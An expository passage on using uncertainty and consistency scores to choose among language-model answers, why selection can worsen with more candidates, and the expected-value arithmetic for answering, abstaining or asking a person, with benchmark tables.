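A question-level score can be used to choose between models, since each model has its own score for the question, but not among one model's answers. Zhang and colleagues chose between models using LUQ, their consistency score for long answers. Their method, LUQ-Ensemble, has several models answer the same question and returns an answer from the model with the lowest uncertainty.

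The table shows the results on biographies. Factuality is the average FActScore, with refusals counted as zero. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the method matters more than the absolute figures.

| Models | Best single model | LUQ-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2-70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna-33B | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Yi-34B-Chat, Tulu-2-70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Vicuna-33B | 67.3% | 67.4% |
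| GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Yi-34B-Chat | 72.1% | 76.6% |

The gain was largest when the models were about equally good. In the third group, GPT-3.5 was so much better than the others that it supplied 92% of the answers, which left little room for improvement.

The gain in the last row may have little to do with detecting errors. GPT-4 refused to write roughly 13% of the biographies, and Zhang and colleagues gave each refusal a factuality of zero and the maximum uncertainty. The ensemble therefore replaced each refusal with another model's answer whenever another model had given one. If those replacements averaged 34% accuracy, they would account for the whole gain of 4.5 points. The models in the first group almost never refused, so that group's gain of 5.6 points is better evidence that the score helps.

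A bad score can make an ensemble worse than its best member. When Zhang and colleagues chose between models by eccentricity, factuality fell from 47.2% to 43.3%. Even a good consistency score can favour the wrong model. Suppose that, when asked for Australia's capital, one model always answers Sydney and another answers Canberra nine times out of ten. The first has the lower uncertainty, so the program returns Sydney. Here the program ignores the disagreement between the models, which would show that at least one of them is wrong.

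### More candidates, more chances to go wrong

Drawing more candidates can only raise the oracle accuracy, but it can lower the accuracy of selection. The program returns the candidate with the highest score, which may be high because the answer is good or because the score is wrong. With more candidates, at least one is more likely to have a badly inflated score.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but always get the top score. The chance of including such an answer grows quickly with the number of candidates.

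| Candidates | Chance of at least one such answer |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

This fault would barely change the result of an ordinary test of the score, since it affects one answer in a hundred. But with 256 candidates, the program would return one of the affected answers almost every time.

Kang and colleagues found that choosing by perplexity often selects outputs that contain no answer, for instance because the model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Such text is very predictable, so its tokens have high probabilities. On LiveBench-Math, selection by self-certainty kept improving up to 64 candidates, while the other probability-based measures levelled off or declined after 16. The high probability of text without an answer may also explain why choosing by average token probability gave Qwen2.5-3B only 32% in the test by Nguyen and colleagues,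 who kept empty and garbled outputs among the candidates.

The method of combining scores can create the fault even if the score itself is reasonable. Kang and colleagues also tried averaging self-certainty over all candidates with the same final answer and returning the answer with the highest average. On MATH, this gave 46.9% with 8 candidates and 32.9% with 64, compared with 49.1% from taking the first usable answer. A common answer has an average close to the model's typical self-certainty, while an answer that occurs once has only a single score, which may be unusually high by chance. More candidates bring more of these one-off answers, so one of them is more likely to have the highest average. Adding the scores instead of averaging them gave 63.5% with 64 candidates, because an answer's total also rises with the number of candidates that share it.

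Training a scorer can remove some faults, depending on the labels. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied decisions that apply written rules to a case, such as whether an insurance policy covers a claim. A model can reach the right decision for a bad reason. In one example, it correctly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline, even though the claimant had a valid waiver. The real ground for rejection is that the policy doesn't cover the loss. Across six models, 25% to 77% of the correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds.

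Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for whether an answer's stated grounds were complete, and compared it with others trained only on whether the decision was right. For every number of candidates above one, the model trained on grounds selected answers with more complete grounds than the others did. Its average accuracy was also higher for most numbers of candidates.

The accuracy result is more informative, because the first measure scores what the model was trained to find. The grounds labels also came from an automatic procedure, which agreed with human reviewers on 84% of 360 responses. A scorer trained on these labels could learn the procedure's mistakes, and the test wouldn't detect them because it uses the same procedure.

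A program can limit the damage by drawing fewer candidates, combining the score with a vote, or subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each reward. The penalty requires error bounds on the rewards. To choose the number of candidates, a developer needs to measure accuracy at several values, since a score that improves accuracy with 8 candidates may reduce it with 64.

### Answering, abstaining or asking a person

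In the example with two questions, the score couldn't improve selection, but it would work perfectly for abstaining. If the program answered only when the uncertainty was below 0.5, it would answer question one correctly and decline question two. Abstaining avoids wrong answers but doesn't produce more right ones, so the person who asked question two would still need an answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured this benefit for LUQ. When GPT-3.5 declined the 15% of biographies with the highest uncertainty, the factuality of the rest rose from 68.3% to 75.0%. For Tulu-2-70B, it rose from 47.2% to 53.3%. The ensemble of Tulu, Gemini and Vicuna reached a similar 52.8% while answering nearly every request, but it required running three models.

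Whether to abstain depends on what a mistake would cost. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, assign a value of +1 to a right answer, −L to a wrong one and −C to an unnecessary refusal, which sends the user elsewhere for help. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected value of giving it is p − (1 − p)L. This is at least as good as refusing when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

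With C = 2, the value that Lei and colleagues mainly use, the threshold rises with the cost of an error.

| Cost of a wrong answer, L | Lowest probability at which to answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

In the example with two questions, a random answer to question two has a 25% chance of being right. At L = 10, the expected value is −7.25 for giving a random answer, −2 for declining and +1 for perfect selection. A program that can't select among its answers therefore does better to decline.

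The rule requires a calibrated probability, whereas selection only requires ranking the answers correctly. If a program treated Sydney's vote share of 0.6 as the probability that Sydney is correct, it would answer when L is 5 and decline when L is 10. The true probability is zero, so it should decline in both cases. The probe of Xi and colleagues could be more useful here than it was for selection, since it is well calibrated on many factual questions. A program could choose an answer by majority vote and then use the probe to decide whether to show it, though it could still show an answer based on a consistent misconception.

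Lei and colleagues tested 20 recent models on 15,000 questions. Half can be answered, and half should be refused because they lack information or contain a false premise. Language models estimated how serious each error would be by comparing questions four at a time. The final measure, UtilityAUC, ranges from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Answerable questions right | Other questions refused | UtilityAUC |
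|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 82% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 92% | 0.82 |

The model that answered the most questions correctly had the lowest score of the three because it also answered many questions it should have refused. Switching on reasoning had a similar effect on MiMo V2.5. The model answered 74% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 60%, but refused only 58% of the unanswerable ones, down from 82%. Its UtilityAUC fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

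These rankings depend on the mix of questions. Half of the test rewards refusals, which favours cautious models, and the rankings might differ for a service whose users mostly ask answerable questions. The main comparison used only each model's decision to answer or refuse, so it doesn't test how well a graded uncertainty score would guide that decision.

Asking a person is a third option, and the same arithmetic applies. If a person always answers correctly but the consultation costs k, the result is worth 1 − k. The program should then ask whenever

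p < 1 − k / (1 + L)

With L = 10 and k = 2, the model should ask when the probability is below 0.82. Asking is then worth −1 and refusing −2, so the model should never refuse. If k were 4, asking would be worth −3, and refusing would be the better choice for doubtful answers. The calculation assumes that the person knows the answer. Asking someone who also believes that Australia's capital is Sydney would lower the payoff by k without preventing the error.
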